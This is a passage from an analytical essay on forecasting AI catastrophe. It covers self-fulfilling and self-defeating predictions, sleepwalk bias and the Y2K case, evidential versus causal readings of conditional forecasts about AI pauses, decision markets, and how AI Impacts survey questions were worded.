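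For example, suppose people react more strongly to higher forecasts, so that publishing a forecast of *p* makes the true probability of catastrophe 0.6 − 0.5*p*. If the forecaster publishes 60%, the true probability is 30%. If she publishes 30%, it is 45%. But if she publishes 40%, it is 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, so her forecast is right because she has allowed for people's reaction to it.

She could find this number by trial and error if the same situation kept coming up. Starting from 60%, she would publish 30%, then 45%, then 37.5%, then about 41%, getting closer to 40% each time. She can't practise like this with AI catastrophe, so she would have to work out in advance how people would react. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that this would require her to know a lot, including how far people will believe her. Suppose they react only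 half as much as she expects, so that the true probability is 0.6 − 0.25*p*. The correct forecast is then 48%, and if she publishes 40%, the true risk will be 50%.

The result also fails if the reaction isn't continuous. Suppose governments ignore any published risk below 30%, but at 30% or above they act and cut the risk from 60% to 10%. The forecaster then can't publish an accurate number, because the risk is 60% if she publishes less than 30% and 10% if she publishes 30% or more.

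This problem depends on her knowing the threshold exactly. If she thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere between 20% and 40%, the chance that governments act rises gradually with the number she publishes. She can publish 31.4%, which gives a 57% chance that governments act and an overall risk of 0.57 × 0.1 + 0.43 × 0.6, or about 31%. The forecast is correct given what she knows, although anyone who knew the threshold would put the risk at either 10% or 60%. A reader who commented on *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* made a similar point. He thought that smooth reactions were typical for quantities such as degrees of warming, and that jumps were "pathological cases", such as when a friend deliberately thwarts your prediction of his half-marathon time.

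A forecaster who faces a known threshold many times can also randomise. She could publish a figure just under 30% two times in five and exactly 30% the rest of the time. The average risk would be 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30, so disasters would follow about 30% of her forecasts of about 30%. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that an algorithm can find forecasts that match outcomes on average in this way, even when the reaction to them changes abruptly. He also shows that such forecasts can be useless, explaining none of the variation in outcomes. In the example, the public would hear "about 30%" every time, although the risk would be 60% after the lower figure and 10% after the higher one.

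Continuity is harder to guarantee for a whole economy, where people react to one another as well as to the forecaster. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. So the 1954 work shows that correct public forecasts are possible, but not that one always exists.

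### Several right answers

Several different forecasts about a race can each come true if people believe them. Palacio-Vera divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do what they expect others to do. Drivers avoiding traffic are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. Hermits tend to make forecasts self-defeating, and trackers tend to make them self-fulfilling. AI companies in a race are trackers if each one hurries because it expects the others to hurry.

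Suppose a widely trusted forecaster publishes her estimate of the chance that the leading companies will race to superintelligence. If she publishes 30% or less, most of them hold back and the true chance is 10%. If she publishes 70% or more, they all hurry and the true chance is 90%. Between those two figures, the true chance rises steadily with her estimate. The table compares this race with the earlier examples of a gradual reaction and a known threshold.

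| Published chance | True chance of catastrophe, gradual reaction | True chance of catastrophe, threshold at 30% | True chance of a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 60% | 10% |
| 30% | 45% | 10% | 10% |
| 40% | 40% | 10% | 30% |
| 50% | 35% | 10% | 50% |
| 90% | 15% | 10% | 90% |

With the gradual reaction, 40% is the only forecast that is right once published. No forecast is right with the threshold, while 10%, 50% and 90% are all right in the race. The 50% forecast is fragile because a small error grows with each correction. If the forecaster publishes 52%, the true chance becomes 54%. If she corrects her forecast to 54%, the chance becomes 58%, and further corrections take it to 66%, 82% and finally 90%.

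She can't choose which of the three forecasts to publish on accuracy alone. Forecasters often score accuracy by the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if it happens and 0 otherwise. Her expected error is 0.25 at 50% but only 0.09 at 10% or 90%. If she cared only about her score, she would avoid 50% and be indifferent between a world that probably races and one that probably doesn't, even though everyone else strongly prefers one of them. If she knows that her forecast will determine how likely a race is, choosing it is closer to making policy than to forecasting.

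Machine-learning researchers study the same problem under the name *performative prediction*, which Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. Using a model can change the data it is meant to predict. For example, a video site predicts that someone will like a video and displays it prominently, which leads the person to click on it. A model is "stable" if it predicts the data produced by its own use at least as well as any other model would. It is "optimal" if no other model would have a lower error when each is measured on the data produced by its own use. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because their users see no evidence against them, even if a different model would have done better. They also note that a model's owner can reduce its errors by learning about people or by steering them into behaviour that is easier to predict.

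Few AI forecasters have that much influence. If publishing a forecast barely changes what people do, the correct public forecast is almost the same as the private one, and the main difficulty is working out the private one. Grunberg and Modigliani drew a similar conclusion about social forecasting in general.

### Sleepwalk bias

In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), Stefan Schubert argued that forecasters usually err in their private forecasts by underestimating how much others will do to avoid a disaster, and so predict too often that the world will sleepwalk into one. He cited Marx, who expected the ruling classes to do nothing effective to prevent a revolution, and predictions of environmental disaster and resource exhaustion.

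Schubert suggested two causes: extending a trend is easier than working out how people will try to stop it, and people confuse predictions with warnings. In his sense, a prediction is what the speaker would bet on, while a warning is what the speaker thinks will happen unless someone takes appropriate action. A warning that sounds like a prediction will seem too pessimistic if readers judge it as one.

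He also saw why a forecaster might prefer a prediction to a conditional warning. People expect some response to a serious danger, so a warning about what will happen if nobody acts describes a world they don't expect to see. A prediction that disaster is likely despite efforts to prevent it is much more alarming. A forecaster who wants action therefore has a reason to predict disaster and hope that the prediction leads people to prevent it.

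This explains the temptation well, but giving in to it is dishonest if the forecaster wouldn't bet on the number. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* describes climate scientists in a similar position. They tend to be more conservative in scientific papers than in the popular media. The post attributes this to a fear that forecasts counting on society's response would weaken that response. The fear may be exaggerated, because people often understand that a forecast already includes their own work. The post gives the example of the footballer Mohamed Salah, who doesn't conclude from predictions of a Liverpool win that he needn't score.

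Schubert's readers replied with examples of disasters that people failed to prevent. Diplomats had more than a month to stop the First World War. The crew of the *Titanic* had over two and a half hours after the collision, and still launched lifeboats with empty seats. Traders before the 2008 financial crisis trusted the authorities to prevent a severe recession. Schubert answered that sleepwalking does happen, but less often than people predict. His answer is fair, because the First World War counts against him only if people at the time expected the diplomats to succeed, and so predicted too little sleepwalking rather than too much.

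A harder objection was that nobody had collected a representative sample. A list of famous predictions of doom that failed can't show how often such predictions fail. One reader offered climate change as a disaster that was happening despite the warnings, and another disputed whether it had happened yet. Even the failures are hard to classify. A reader pointed out that Malthus had said food would run out *if* population grew without limit, and it hadn't. Another doubted that the peaceful collapse of the Soviet Union, which surprised almost everyone, was a case of people foreseeing nuclear war and avoiding it. There is also an opposite bias, because a danger that engineers fix early may never become famous enough to be listed.

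In reply to comments, Schubert wrote that sleepwalking is more likely when a disaster arrives too fast, is hard to see coming, or seems less pressing than other concerns. It is also more likely when people are in conflict or leave the work to one another, or when the problem is technically harder than they thought. He tentatively counted advanced AI among the dangers that people might not see in time. A fast takeoff during a race between companies would meet several of his conditions, so his argument is less reassuring about AI than about slow, visible problems.

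### The year-2000 bug

One of Schubert's examples is the year-2000 computer bug, or Y2K, which is unusually useful because the deadline was fixed and countries prepared to very different degrees. Many programmers had stored years as two digits to save space, so their programs would treat 2000 as 1900. During the 1990s experts warned that power, banking and transport might fail together at midnight on 31 December 1999. Organisations spent an estimated $300 billion to $500 billion worldwide on checks and repairs, and almost nothing serious went wrong. This could be because the repairs worked or because the bug was never going to cause a disaster.

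Martyn Thomas, who led Deloitte & Touche's international Y2K work, takes the first view. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas 2017), he lists faults that engineers found in time. When a Swedish utility set the clocks in a reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, the computers shut the reactor down. When Chrysler did the same at a car plant in 1997, the security system wouldn't let anyone in or out. Some faults survived the repairs. A program used in nine British hospitals miscalculated women's ages from January 2000, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Nobody noticed the error until a health visitor saw that an unusual number of babies were being born with the condition.

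The economist John Quiggin takes the second view. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he argues that most of the money was wasted, and that for all but a few critical systems the sensible policy was "fix on failure", or waiting to see what broke. His best evidence is the places that did little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and many small businesses and schools made no preparations, but few of them had trouble. He had also made his case beforehand. Consultants at the Gartner Group had estimated that 35% of failures would happen during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. No critical system was reported to have failed in 1999, so by that estimate none should have been expected to fail in 2000.

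Some official figures support him. The final report of the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), calls the spending necessary but finds the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising". Forecasts in late 1998 and early 1999 had put the failure rate of embedded chips, the small processors inside machines such as lifts and pumps, at 2% to 3%. Tests in late 1999 pointed to a rate of 0.001%, at least two thousand times lower.

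Defenders of the repairs reply that latecomers benefited from other people's work. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a coordinating body set up with United Nations backing, reported that repairing a line of business software cost $1 to $2 in 1996 but only a few pennies later, because programmers had built better tools. By then engineers also knew which devices were worth checking. The Senate committee added that many foreign organisations had set their clocks back, which is a cheap, temporary repair.

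Italy is also a weaker comparison than it looks, because it did spend money on the problem. According to estimates for 1999 that Thomas quotes, Italy spent about $97 per telephone line, about half of the $195 spent in the United States. But on the same kind of measure, spending ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, and the Cooperation Center saw no significant difference in outcomes. If the danger had been as widespread as the warnings suggested, Bulgaria should have suffered more.

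Most plausibly, a few critical systems did need repair in advance, and much of the remaining work could have waited or cost far less. Quiggin always exempted critical systems from "fix on failure". In a later blog post, *Y2K*, he recalls serving on the board of a government body that was advised to check even its microwave ovens. But the hospital program also counts against his policy, because "fix on failure" works only if somebody notices the failure. Quiggin also complains that hardly anyone seriously evaluated the costs and benefits, and 25 years later the two sides still hadn't changed their minds.

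Y2K only partly illustrates sleepwalk bias. Some pessimists underestimated how much people would repair, as Schubert says, but many also overestimated what would happen without repairs. Either error leads to a prediction of disaster followed by a quiet New Year. Thomas concedes that people exaggerated the threat, partly to sell equipment and partly to get others to act. Quiggin explains that hardly anyone in a large organisation opposed repairs because managers who recommended waiting would be blamed for any failure, while those who recommended repairs could credit them if nothing failed.

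The case also includes both of Merton's effects and a successful public forecast. Warnings of computer failure prompted repairs that made failure less likely. Warnings of a financial panic risked causing one, and at least one bank ran out of cash and closed for a day. Reassuring statements helped prevent a wider run, which helped make the statements true. From September 1999 the Cooperation Center published three reports with all-things-considered forecasts. These took the repairs into account and correctly predicted few, if any, serious disruptions.

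### Forecasting one's own decisions

A forecaster who also makes the decision has a different problem. When the head of an AI laboratory gives a 70% chance that her company will race its rivals, she is forecasting something she can decide herself.

Some philosophers think that a person can't coherently assign probabilities to her own options while she is deciding between them. Wolfgang Spohn argued in the 1970s that a model of rational decision shouldn't contain such probabilities, and Isaac Levi later defended the view with the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". One argument for it starts from de Finetti's use of fair betting prices to measure belief. A fair price for a bet on one's own action makes little sense, because a person can buy the bet and then perform the action. The price she will pay depends on how much she minds performing it, and doesn't reveal what she believed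 beforehand. Levi also argued that someone who is certain she will choose rationally, and knows which option is best, has to treat the others as things she won't do, so they are no longer open to her and she has nothing left to decide.

James Joyce, a philosopher at Michigan, replied in 2002 that the argument from bets shows only that bets are a bad way to measure such beliefs. Even if a thermometer warms the water, the water had a temperature beforehand. He did think these beliefs are unusual, because a person who regards her choice as free doesn't need to base her belief about it on past evidence. Becoming convinced that she will do something can itself help make her do it. Hájek's 2016 paper "Deliberation Welcomes Prediction" also rejects the argument from bets and defends self-prediction more broadly.

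The replies seem stronger. A diner can be fairly sure that she will order the fish and still read the rest of the menu. If a colleague who knows the head of the laboratory well is 90% sure what she will decide, it would be odd if she had to ignore evidence that is available to him. But Levi and Spohn are right that the probability she assigns to a choice isn't a reason to make it. When the head of the laboratory is the person deciding, "we will probably race" is no argument for racing. If her belief about her own choice tends to make itself true, many different probabilities may be self-consistent fixed points, and she can't use any of them to work out what to do.

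The thesis also applies only to choices that someone is making now. A board can still sensibly ask how likely it is to keep a promise next year if rivals are ahead and investors are impatient. In a well-known 1986 example from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, a professor is the best person to review a book but would probably never get round to writing the review if he accepted. His likely failure gives him a reason to decline. A company that expects to break a voluntary pause has a similar reason to want an agreement that outsiders can enforce. But the professor could also accept and write the review, and a company that treats its own weakness as a fixed fact ignores the possibility that it could keep the pause.

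Because a company is made up of many people, a safety researcher who works there can forecast what management will do much as an outsider would. One laboratory can also forecast another. These forecasts become a problem when every laboratory treats the race as a fact about the others. Each may be right that its rivals will hurry, but its own public forecast is part of what makes them hurry.

### One forecast for each response

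*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends avoiding the problem by publishing a separate forecast for each way society might respond. The forecaster in the report's first example put the risk at 5% with a strong public response and 30% without one, and gave the strong response a 40% chance. If publishing her figures raises that chance to 60%, the overall risk falls from 20% to 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.30, or 15%. Her published overall figure of 20% is then wrong, but the 5% and the 30% can both still be right, because publication changed only the chance of a strong response.

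The remedy works only if the stated responses cover everything publication might change. "A strong public response" could mean a treaty that governments negotiate over a year, or a hasty ban that drives researchers to countries with fewer safeguards. If publishing the forecast makes a hasty ban more likely, it raises the risk *given* a strong response, and the 5% is no longer right either. She can separate the two kinds of response and add conditions for what companies and rival governments do, but the combinations soon multiply, and she will know very little about most of them.

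The conditional figures also help the forecaster find an overall risk that stays accurate once published. Suppose she thinks the chance of a strong response is 20% plus the overall risk she publishes. If she ignored readers' reactions to her forecast, she would assume a 20% chance of a response and publish a risk of 25%. The chance of a response would then rise to 45%, and the true risk would be about 19%. If she publishes 20%, the chance of a response is 40% and the true risk matches the published 20%.

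The forecaster avoids an error of only six percentage points, which is small compared with the other uncertainties in any estimate of AI catastrophe. Most forecasters can therefore publish their conditional figures with a rough overall one and not worry much about how the forecast will affect the outcome. The head of a laboratory has more influence, and she has less excuse for being vague because one of the conditions is what her own company will do, and she can state her intentions.

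## Likely given a policy, or made likely by it

A government considering a pause in AI development might ask a forecaster how likely catastrophe is if there is a pause and if there isn't. Both estimates can be correct and still lead the government to the worse choice. The risk may be higher if there is a pause because pausing is dangerous, or because governments pause when they have seen something frightening.

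Medicine has the same problem. The blogger Dynomight notes in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) that people with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But people with high levels also tend to be richer and thinner and to smoke less, and randomised trials suggest that the vitamin itself might reduce the risk a little. An insurer who learns a customer's vitamin D level can use the 56% figure to estimate the risk of death, but a customer can't use it to decide whether to buy supplements because it doesn't measure their effect.

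### A pause that looks dangerous

On the *evidential reading*, a conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if we learn that a government adopted a policy. On the *causal reading*, it gives the probability if we bring the policy about. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes the two. P(C | pause) is the probability of catastrophe if we learn that there is a pause, and P(C | do(pause)) is the probability of catastrophe if someone imposes one. The *do-operator* removes the link between the pause and its usual causes and leaves everything else unchanged.

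Suppose there is a 30% chance that alarming evidence about AI appears. If it does, governments pause with probability 0.6, and if it doesn't, with probability 0.1. Without a pause, the risk of catastrophe is 50% in the alarming case and 10% otherwise. A pause halves the risk in both cases. Out of 10,000 equally likely futures, we would expect:

| Alarming evidence | Pause | Futures | Catastrophes | Risk |
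|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1,800 | 450 | 25% |
| Yes | No | 1,200 | 600 | 50% |
| No | Yes | 700 | 35 | 5% |
| No | No | 6,300 | 630 | 10% |

To get the evidential figures, divide the catastrophes by the futures, first for the rows with a pause and then for the rows without one:

P(C | pause) = (450 + 35) / (1,800 + 700) = 485 / 2,500 = 19.4%

P(C | no pause) = (600 + 630) / (1,200 + 6,300) = 1,230 / 7,500 = 16.4%

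Pauses seem to make things worse. The reason is that 72% of the futures with a pause contain alarming evidence, compared with 16% of those without. To get the causal figures, keep the chance of alarming evidence at 30%, because imposing a pause doesn't change what the evidence is:

P(C | do(pause)) = 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.075 + 0.035 = 11%

P(C | do(no pause)) = 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.15 + 0.07 = 22%

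Imposing a pause halves the overall risk because it halves the risk in each case. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Both pairs of figures are correct. A foreign investor who hears only that Washington has announced a pause should change her estimate to 19.4%. An official in Washington who is deciding whether to announce one, and doesn't yet know what the evidence will be, should compare the 11% risk with a pause to the 22% risk without one.

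Pauses look worse the more sensibly governments use them. If governments paused whenever alarming evidence appeared, and only then, the risk would be 25% given a pause and 10% given no pause. But the overall risk would fall from about 17% to 14.5%, because the pauses would come when they did the most good.

The evidential figures can also make a policy look more effective than it is. Suppose a pause has no effect on the risk, which is 5% under competent governments and 30% under incompetent ones. There is a 30% chance that governments are competent. Competent governments pause half the time and incompetent ones a tenth of the time. The risk is then 13% given a pause and 25% given none, so the pause appears to roughly halve the risk even though it has no effect. Kokotajlo's 15% risk under Plan A could mislead in this way if he was picturing the unusually cooperative governments that would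 sign such a deal.

The two readings agree once the condition includes everything that influences both the decision and the risk. An official who knows that alarming evidence has appeared can compare a 25% risk with a pause to a 50% risk without one, and an official who knows that it hasn't can compare 5% to 10%. Both should pause. An official can therefore mostly set aside the dispute in philosophy about whether a rational person should choose the act that would be the best news or the act that would have the best effects. The two theories give different advice in odd cases such as Newcomb's problem, where a very reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in a box only if it expected you to turn down a smaller sum next to it. Turning down the smaller sum is good news, but it can't change what is in the box. When a pause follows published evidence, the official already knows that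 evidence, so she learns nothing more about the risk from her own decision.

### Lower risk or better news

Changes in risk over time can be read in the same two ways. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord contrasts the fall in expected emissions with the drop in risk from new estimates of the climate's sensitivity, a change he calls "not causal, but evidential". When he wrote his book, the IPCC thought that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 °C, which left about a 1 in 6 chance of more than 4.5 °C. It later narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4 °C.

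His emissions example probably combines a real change in the world's path with better information about it. He puts the path between the lower two of the four standard pathways, far below RCP8.5, but RCP8.5 may never have been likely.

News of an AI pause would also affect the risk estimate in two ways, raising it because a pause suggests alarming evidence and lowering it because a pause reduces the danger. In the example, the estimated risk is 17.15% before any news. Hearing of a pause raises the probability of alarming evidence from 30% to 72%. At that probability, the risk without a pause would be 0.72 × 0.5 + 0.28 × 0.1, or 38.8%. The pause halves this to 19.4%, which is still higher than the estimate before the news.

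### Betting on decisions

The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that organisations use betting to compare their options. *Futarchy*, his 2002 summary of the idea for governments, describes two markets in "called-off bets". Traders in the first bet on what national welfare will be if the government adopts a policy, and traders in the second bet on what it will be if the government doesn't. If a market's condition isn't met, its traders get their money back. The government adopts the policy if the welfare estimate from the first market is higher. *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013) works out the full scheme in detail. Voters say what they want and speculators bet on how to get it, while elected representatives oversee the measurement of welfare.

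Prices in such markets are evidential. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by Anders_H, stated the problem in general terms using Pearl's notation. In its example, Kim Jong-un's survival in power affects both whether Hillary Clinton becomes president and whether someone attacks the United States with nuclear weapons, so the market price reflects this common cause as well as anything Clinton would do.

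*Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) gives an example from a real market, though its traders staked only internet points. Prices implied an 18% chance that someone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat in 2022 if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and 5.4% if it didn't. Traders may have thought a no-fly zone would lead to air battles and then to escalation. But they may also have thought that leaders who declared one would be aggressive in other ways, such as by sending tanks. Causation can even run backwards. If voters demand a climate treaty only after emissions have soared, market prices will imply higher emissions with the treaty than without it, even if the treaty has no effect on them.

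Dynomight's later post argues that the problem would remain even if the government promised to follow the market, so that only the price could influence the decision. In its main example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. Someone will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay a dollar per contract if it lands heads, and refund bets on the other coin.

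Suppose traders will learn the truth about B before the market closes. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, B will win and its contracts will pay a dollar. If it always lands tails, A will win and B's buyers will get refunds. At a price of *x*, a contract on B therefore earns 0.59 × (1 − *x*) on average, which is positive for any price below a dollar. A contract on A is worth buying only below 60 cents. So traders pay more for B early on, even though A is slightly more likely to land heads.

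Dynomight also proved that no payment formula solves this as long as the market cancels bets on options whose price ends too low. Two traders might agree about everything that happens when the bet goes ahead but disagree about what would have happened in the cancelled cases. Any formula pays them the same on average, so it gives them no reason to reveal that they disagree.

### Hanson's replies

Hanson described the difficulty in his slides for a 2002 talk, *Conditional Markets*, where he called it "decision selection bias", linked it to Newcomb's problem and said that it seemed uncommon. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), he says that it arises when traders set a price, new information then appears, and someone uses that information to decide. He proposes letting people with inside information trade, announcing when the decision will happen, and using the prices from just before it.

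Some evidence supports him. Bolton Bailey ran the two-coin market as an experiment. Traders at first bid coin B far above coin A, as Dynomight predicted, but Bailey revealed the truth about B a day before the market closed, and the closing prices were right.

Dynomight answered with a harder version, in which nobody knows when the market will close. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that it closes at once and a 1 in 30 chance that the truth about B comes out. Half the time the market therefore closes first, and a contract on B is worth 59 cents. The other half, a buyer gets a dollar if the coin is good and a refund of the price, *U*, if it is bad. The fair price satisfies

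*U* = 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × (0.59 + 0.41*U*), so *U* ≈ 0.74.

This price is wrong even at the moment of decision, and the error can lead to a bad choice. The market would still choose B even if coin A landed heads 70% of the time. Markets of this kind favour options whose effects are very uncertain but might become clear before the decision. For that reason alone, they could choose an untested AI treaty over a modest, well-understood safety rule.

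Hanson agrees that acting on these prices would be a mistake. He suggests opening a new market just before each possible decision time, with "wait" as one of the options. This solves the problem in the coin example, and it would also solve it in the pause example if the evidence were public, because traders would then compare 25% with 50%, or 5% with 10%.

Hanson's remedy is less certain to work when deciders know something that traders don't, which is common in national security. Insiders could correct the prices, but markets often exclude them. The rules of one market on whether AI companies will pause, listed in Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, bar anyone with "material, non-public information" from trading. Such rules protect ordinary traders from better-informed ones, but they also exclude the insiders Hanson wants to let in.

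Dynomight asked whether Hanson was claiming that prices converge on the causal probability. Hanson replied that he took no position on which kind of probability decisions need, and was claiming only that traders and decision-makers should use the same kind. This does not refute Dynomight's central point. The flaw seems fairly described as "minor" for a company that hires on a fixed date using information everyone can see, but it is the main problem for a pause that governments would adopt in a crisis, at a time nobody can announce in advance and partly because of secret intelligence.

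### Deciding at random

A randomised decision is unrelated to the circumstances, so the evidential and causal figures are the same. Randomising also solves a separate problem with the traders' incentives.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash et al., 2011) describes a manager who uses markets to choose between two software developers. The markets give developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If she says so, the manager hires B, and she earns nothing because nobody will find out whether she was right about A. If she pretends that B is hopeless, the manager hires A and she profits from her better forecast. An adviser who has new information about AI pauses but not about the alternatives would have the same reason to make the alternatives look worse.

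Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that no scoring rule can make every forecast honest in a market where the decider always picks the option that looks best. Chen and colleagues extended this result by proving that experts have a strict incentive to be honest only if every option has some chance of being chosen, however bad it looks. The organiser can then divide each payment by the probability that the option is chosen. For example, if an option has a 1% chance, forecasts about it earn a hundred times the usual amount when the decider chooses it. An expert's average payment no longer depends on which option is chosen, so she has no reason to steer the decision. But as the bad options become less likely to be chosen, the amount the organiser could have to pay rises without limit.

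Deciding at random also means sometimes making the wrong decision. Dynomight's 2022 post suggests rolling a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, the market refunds all bets and the government does what it likes, using the prices as a guide. On a 20, the bets stand and a coin toss decides whether to pause. A government that wanted to pause would have a 2.5% chance of being unable to. In the example, a pause cuts the risk of catastrophe by 11 percentage points, so the die adds 0.025 × 11, or about 0.3 points, to that risk. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the added risk would amount to about 22 million expected deaths.

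This could still be worth it, since a government with a 10% chance of choosing wrongly by its own standards would be better off with a reliable market and a 2.5% chance of a forced mistake. But it is hard to believe that a government convinced that a pause would save its citizens would give one up because of a die roll, and traders who expect it to cheat have no reason to be honest. Chen and colleagues admit that even the promise made by the manager in their example, to risk hiring the slower developer, is "simply not credible behavior".

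Random decisions suit smaller choices that come up often. Dynomight proposes betting on a hundred expensive scientific trials, running a random 5% of them to settle the bets on those trials, and using the prices on the rest to choose another 10% to fund. AI regulators could choose which companies to inspect in a similar way. For a single large decision, Hanson has suggested counting bets only if a vote is nearly tied, since chance then largely determines the result. A pause bill that passed or failed by one vote would qualify, though a government with such a narrow mandate might enforce a pause badly.

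Organisations can avoid randomising altogether if they ask for a recommendation instead of an honest forecast for every option. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) show in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that a decider can often pay a single expert so that she profits most by recommending the option the decider would prefer. But relying on one expert loses the market's ability to pool what many people know.

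### Live questions about pauses and regulation

Existing forecasting questions about AI policy mostly don't measure what a policy would do. In one pair of questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, the policy is the outcome and AI progress is the condition. The 52 forecasters who had contributed by July 2025 gave a 30% chance that the United States would restrict computing capacity before 2050 if machines matched human intelligence by 2040, and a 15% chance if they did not.

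These figures show how such questions can mislead when read the other way round. Suppose there is a 50% chance that machines match human intelligence by 2040. Learning that the United States had imposed restrictions would then raise that chance to 0.15 / 0.225, or 67%. If more capable AI is more dangerous, restrictions will look dangerous too, just as the pause did.

In September 2025, a market on the betting site Manifold, *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?*, put an effective international moratorium at 17%, an "AI winter", in which progress stalls, at 33%, and benign superintelligence at 27%. These probabilities are conditional on survival, not on a moratorium. A trader who thinks a moratorium would certainly save everyone but will probably never happen could give the same 17% as one who expects a moratorium but thinks it will achieve little.

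The pause market that Solflare lists is unconditional. In June 2026 it gave a 13% chance that xAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI would pause any AI training or development for safety reasons before 2027. None of these three markets compares the risk of catastrophe with and without a pause.

An earlier workshop, in 2023, came closer to testing policies. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, asked about 20 forecasters and experts to judge them. They put the chance of more than ten organisations being at the forefront of AI in 2030 at 51% or 68%, depending on policy towards AI hardware, though only five or six people answered each question on average. In the workshop's story of a lasting pause, terrorists use AI to blackmail politicians around the world, and the scandal persuades governments to act. The participants may well be right that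 a pause would start that way, but a forecaster who has that story in mind is estimating the risk under a pause for a world that has already had an AI disaster.

### Making a conditional number usable

For a conditional forecast to guide action, the forecaster has to say that it describes the effect of a policy. She should also say who adopts the policy, when, and what they know at the time. She might write: "If the United States and China halted large training runs next January, with the evidence available today, I would put the risk at 11%. If they carried on, I would put it at 22%." Both figures have to assume the same evidence, or the gap between them will partly reflect the difference in evidence and not just the effect of the halt.

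She also needs to say how the policy would come about, because that can change how well it works. In the example, a pause halves the risk whether or not there has been an alarm. But a government that imposed a pause on an unworried public might soon have to abandon it. If pauses without an alarm had no effect, imposing a pause would cut the risk from 22% to 14.5% instead of 11%.

Rivals might also race ahead during a pause, and researchers might use the time to make AI safer. These are effects of the policy, so the forecaster should include them in her estimate. She should hold fixed only what the decision can't influence, such as the evidence that prompted it. If she held rivals' behaviour fixed, she would underestimate the risk of a pause that drives research abroad.

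An official who isn't sure which kind of number she has can ask the forecaster whether it would change if the pause had resulted from a coin toss. In the example, a forecaster who said 19.4% would have to change her answer to 11%.

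## What surveys and forecasting tournaments asked

People who answer a survey about AI risk can't choose what their forecasts are conditional on, because someone else wrote the questions. The public usually sees only the median answer. The best-known figures rest on different assumptions, and few of the underlying questions mention how people might respond to the danger.

### The AI Impacts surveys

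AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of the 2,778 researchers who took part in the autumn of 2023, about 15% of those invited. At the time, they expected AI to need another 22 years to prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish.

For its main timeline question, AI Impacts told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The milestone was high-level machine intelligence, defined as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. The combined forecast of 1,714 researchers gave a 50% chance of reaching the milestone by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

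The 2047 date is therefore a conditional forecast. A war that destroyed the world's chip factories wouldn't count against it. A treaty banning large AI systems is harder to classify, because one respondent might call it a disruption of science and another ordinary politics.

AI Impacts asked a different group of 774 researchers when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. They gave a 50% chance by 2116, which is 69 years later, although the two milestones are nearly the same. This second question didn't include the instruction about disruption, and Grace and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for the gap. But respondents would have to think disruption quite likely for it to explain the gap. If an undisrupted world had a 90% chance of reaching the milestone by 2116, they would have to see a 44% chance that disruption prevents it to bring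 the forecast down to 50%.

Wording seems a more likely cause, because it made a large difference even when the condition stayed the same. AI Impacts asked half its respondents by what year the milestone would reach a given probability, and asked the other half how likely it was by a given year. The first group put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away.

The extinction questions contained no condition about how people would respond. AI Impacts gave each respondent one of three versions.

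| Cause of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Respondents in 2023 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Read literally, all three questions ask for an all-things-considered forecast, but respondents could have assumed that nobody would react. The answers are also inconsistent. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, yet its median was twice as high. The 2022 survey had produced the same two medians.

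In a fourth question, which did include a condition, AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist and to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for extremely bad outcomes, "e.g. human extinction", was only 9%, although the assumption should, if anything, raise the risk. The format of the question apparently mattered more than its condition. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case from another study, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked.

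### Conditions written into the question

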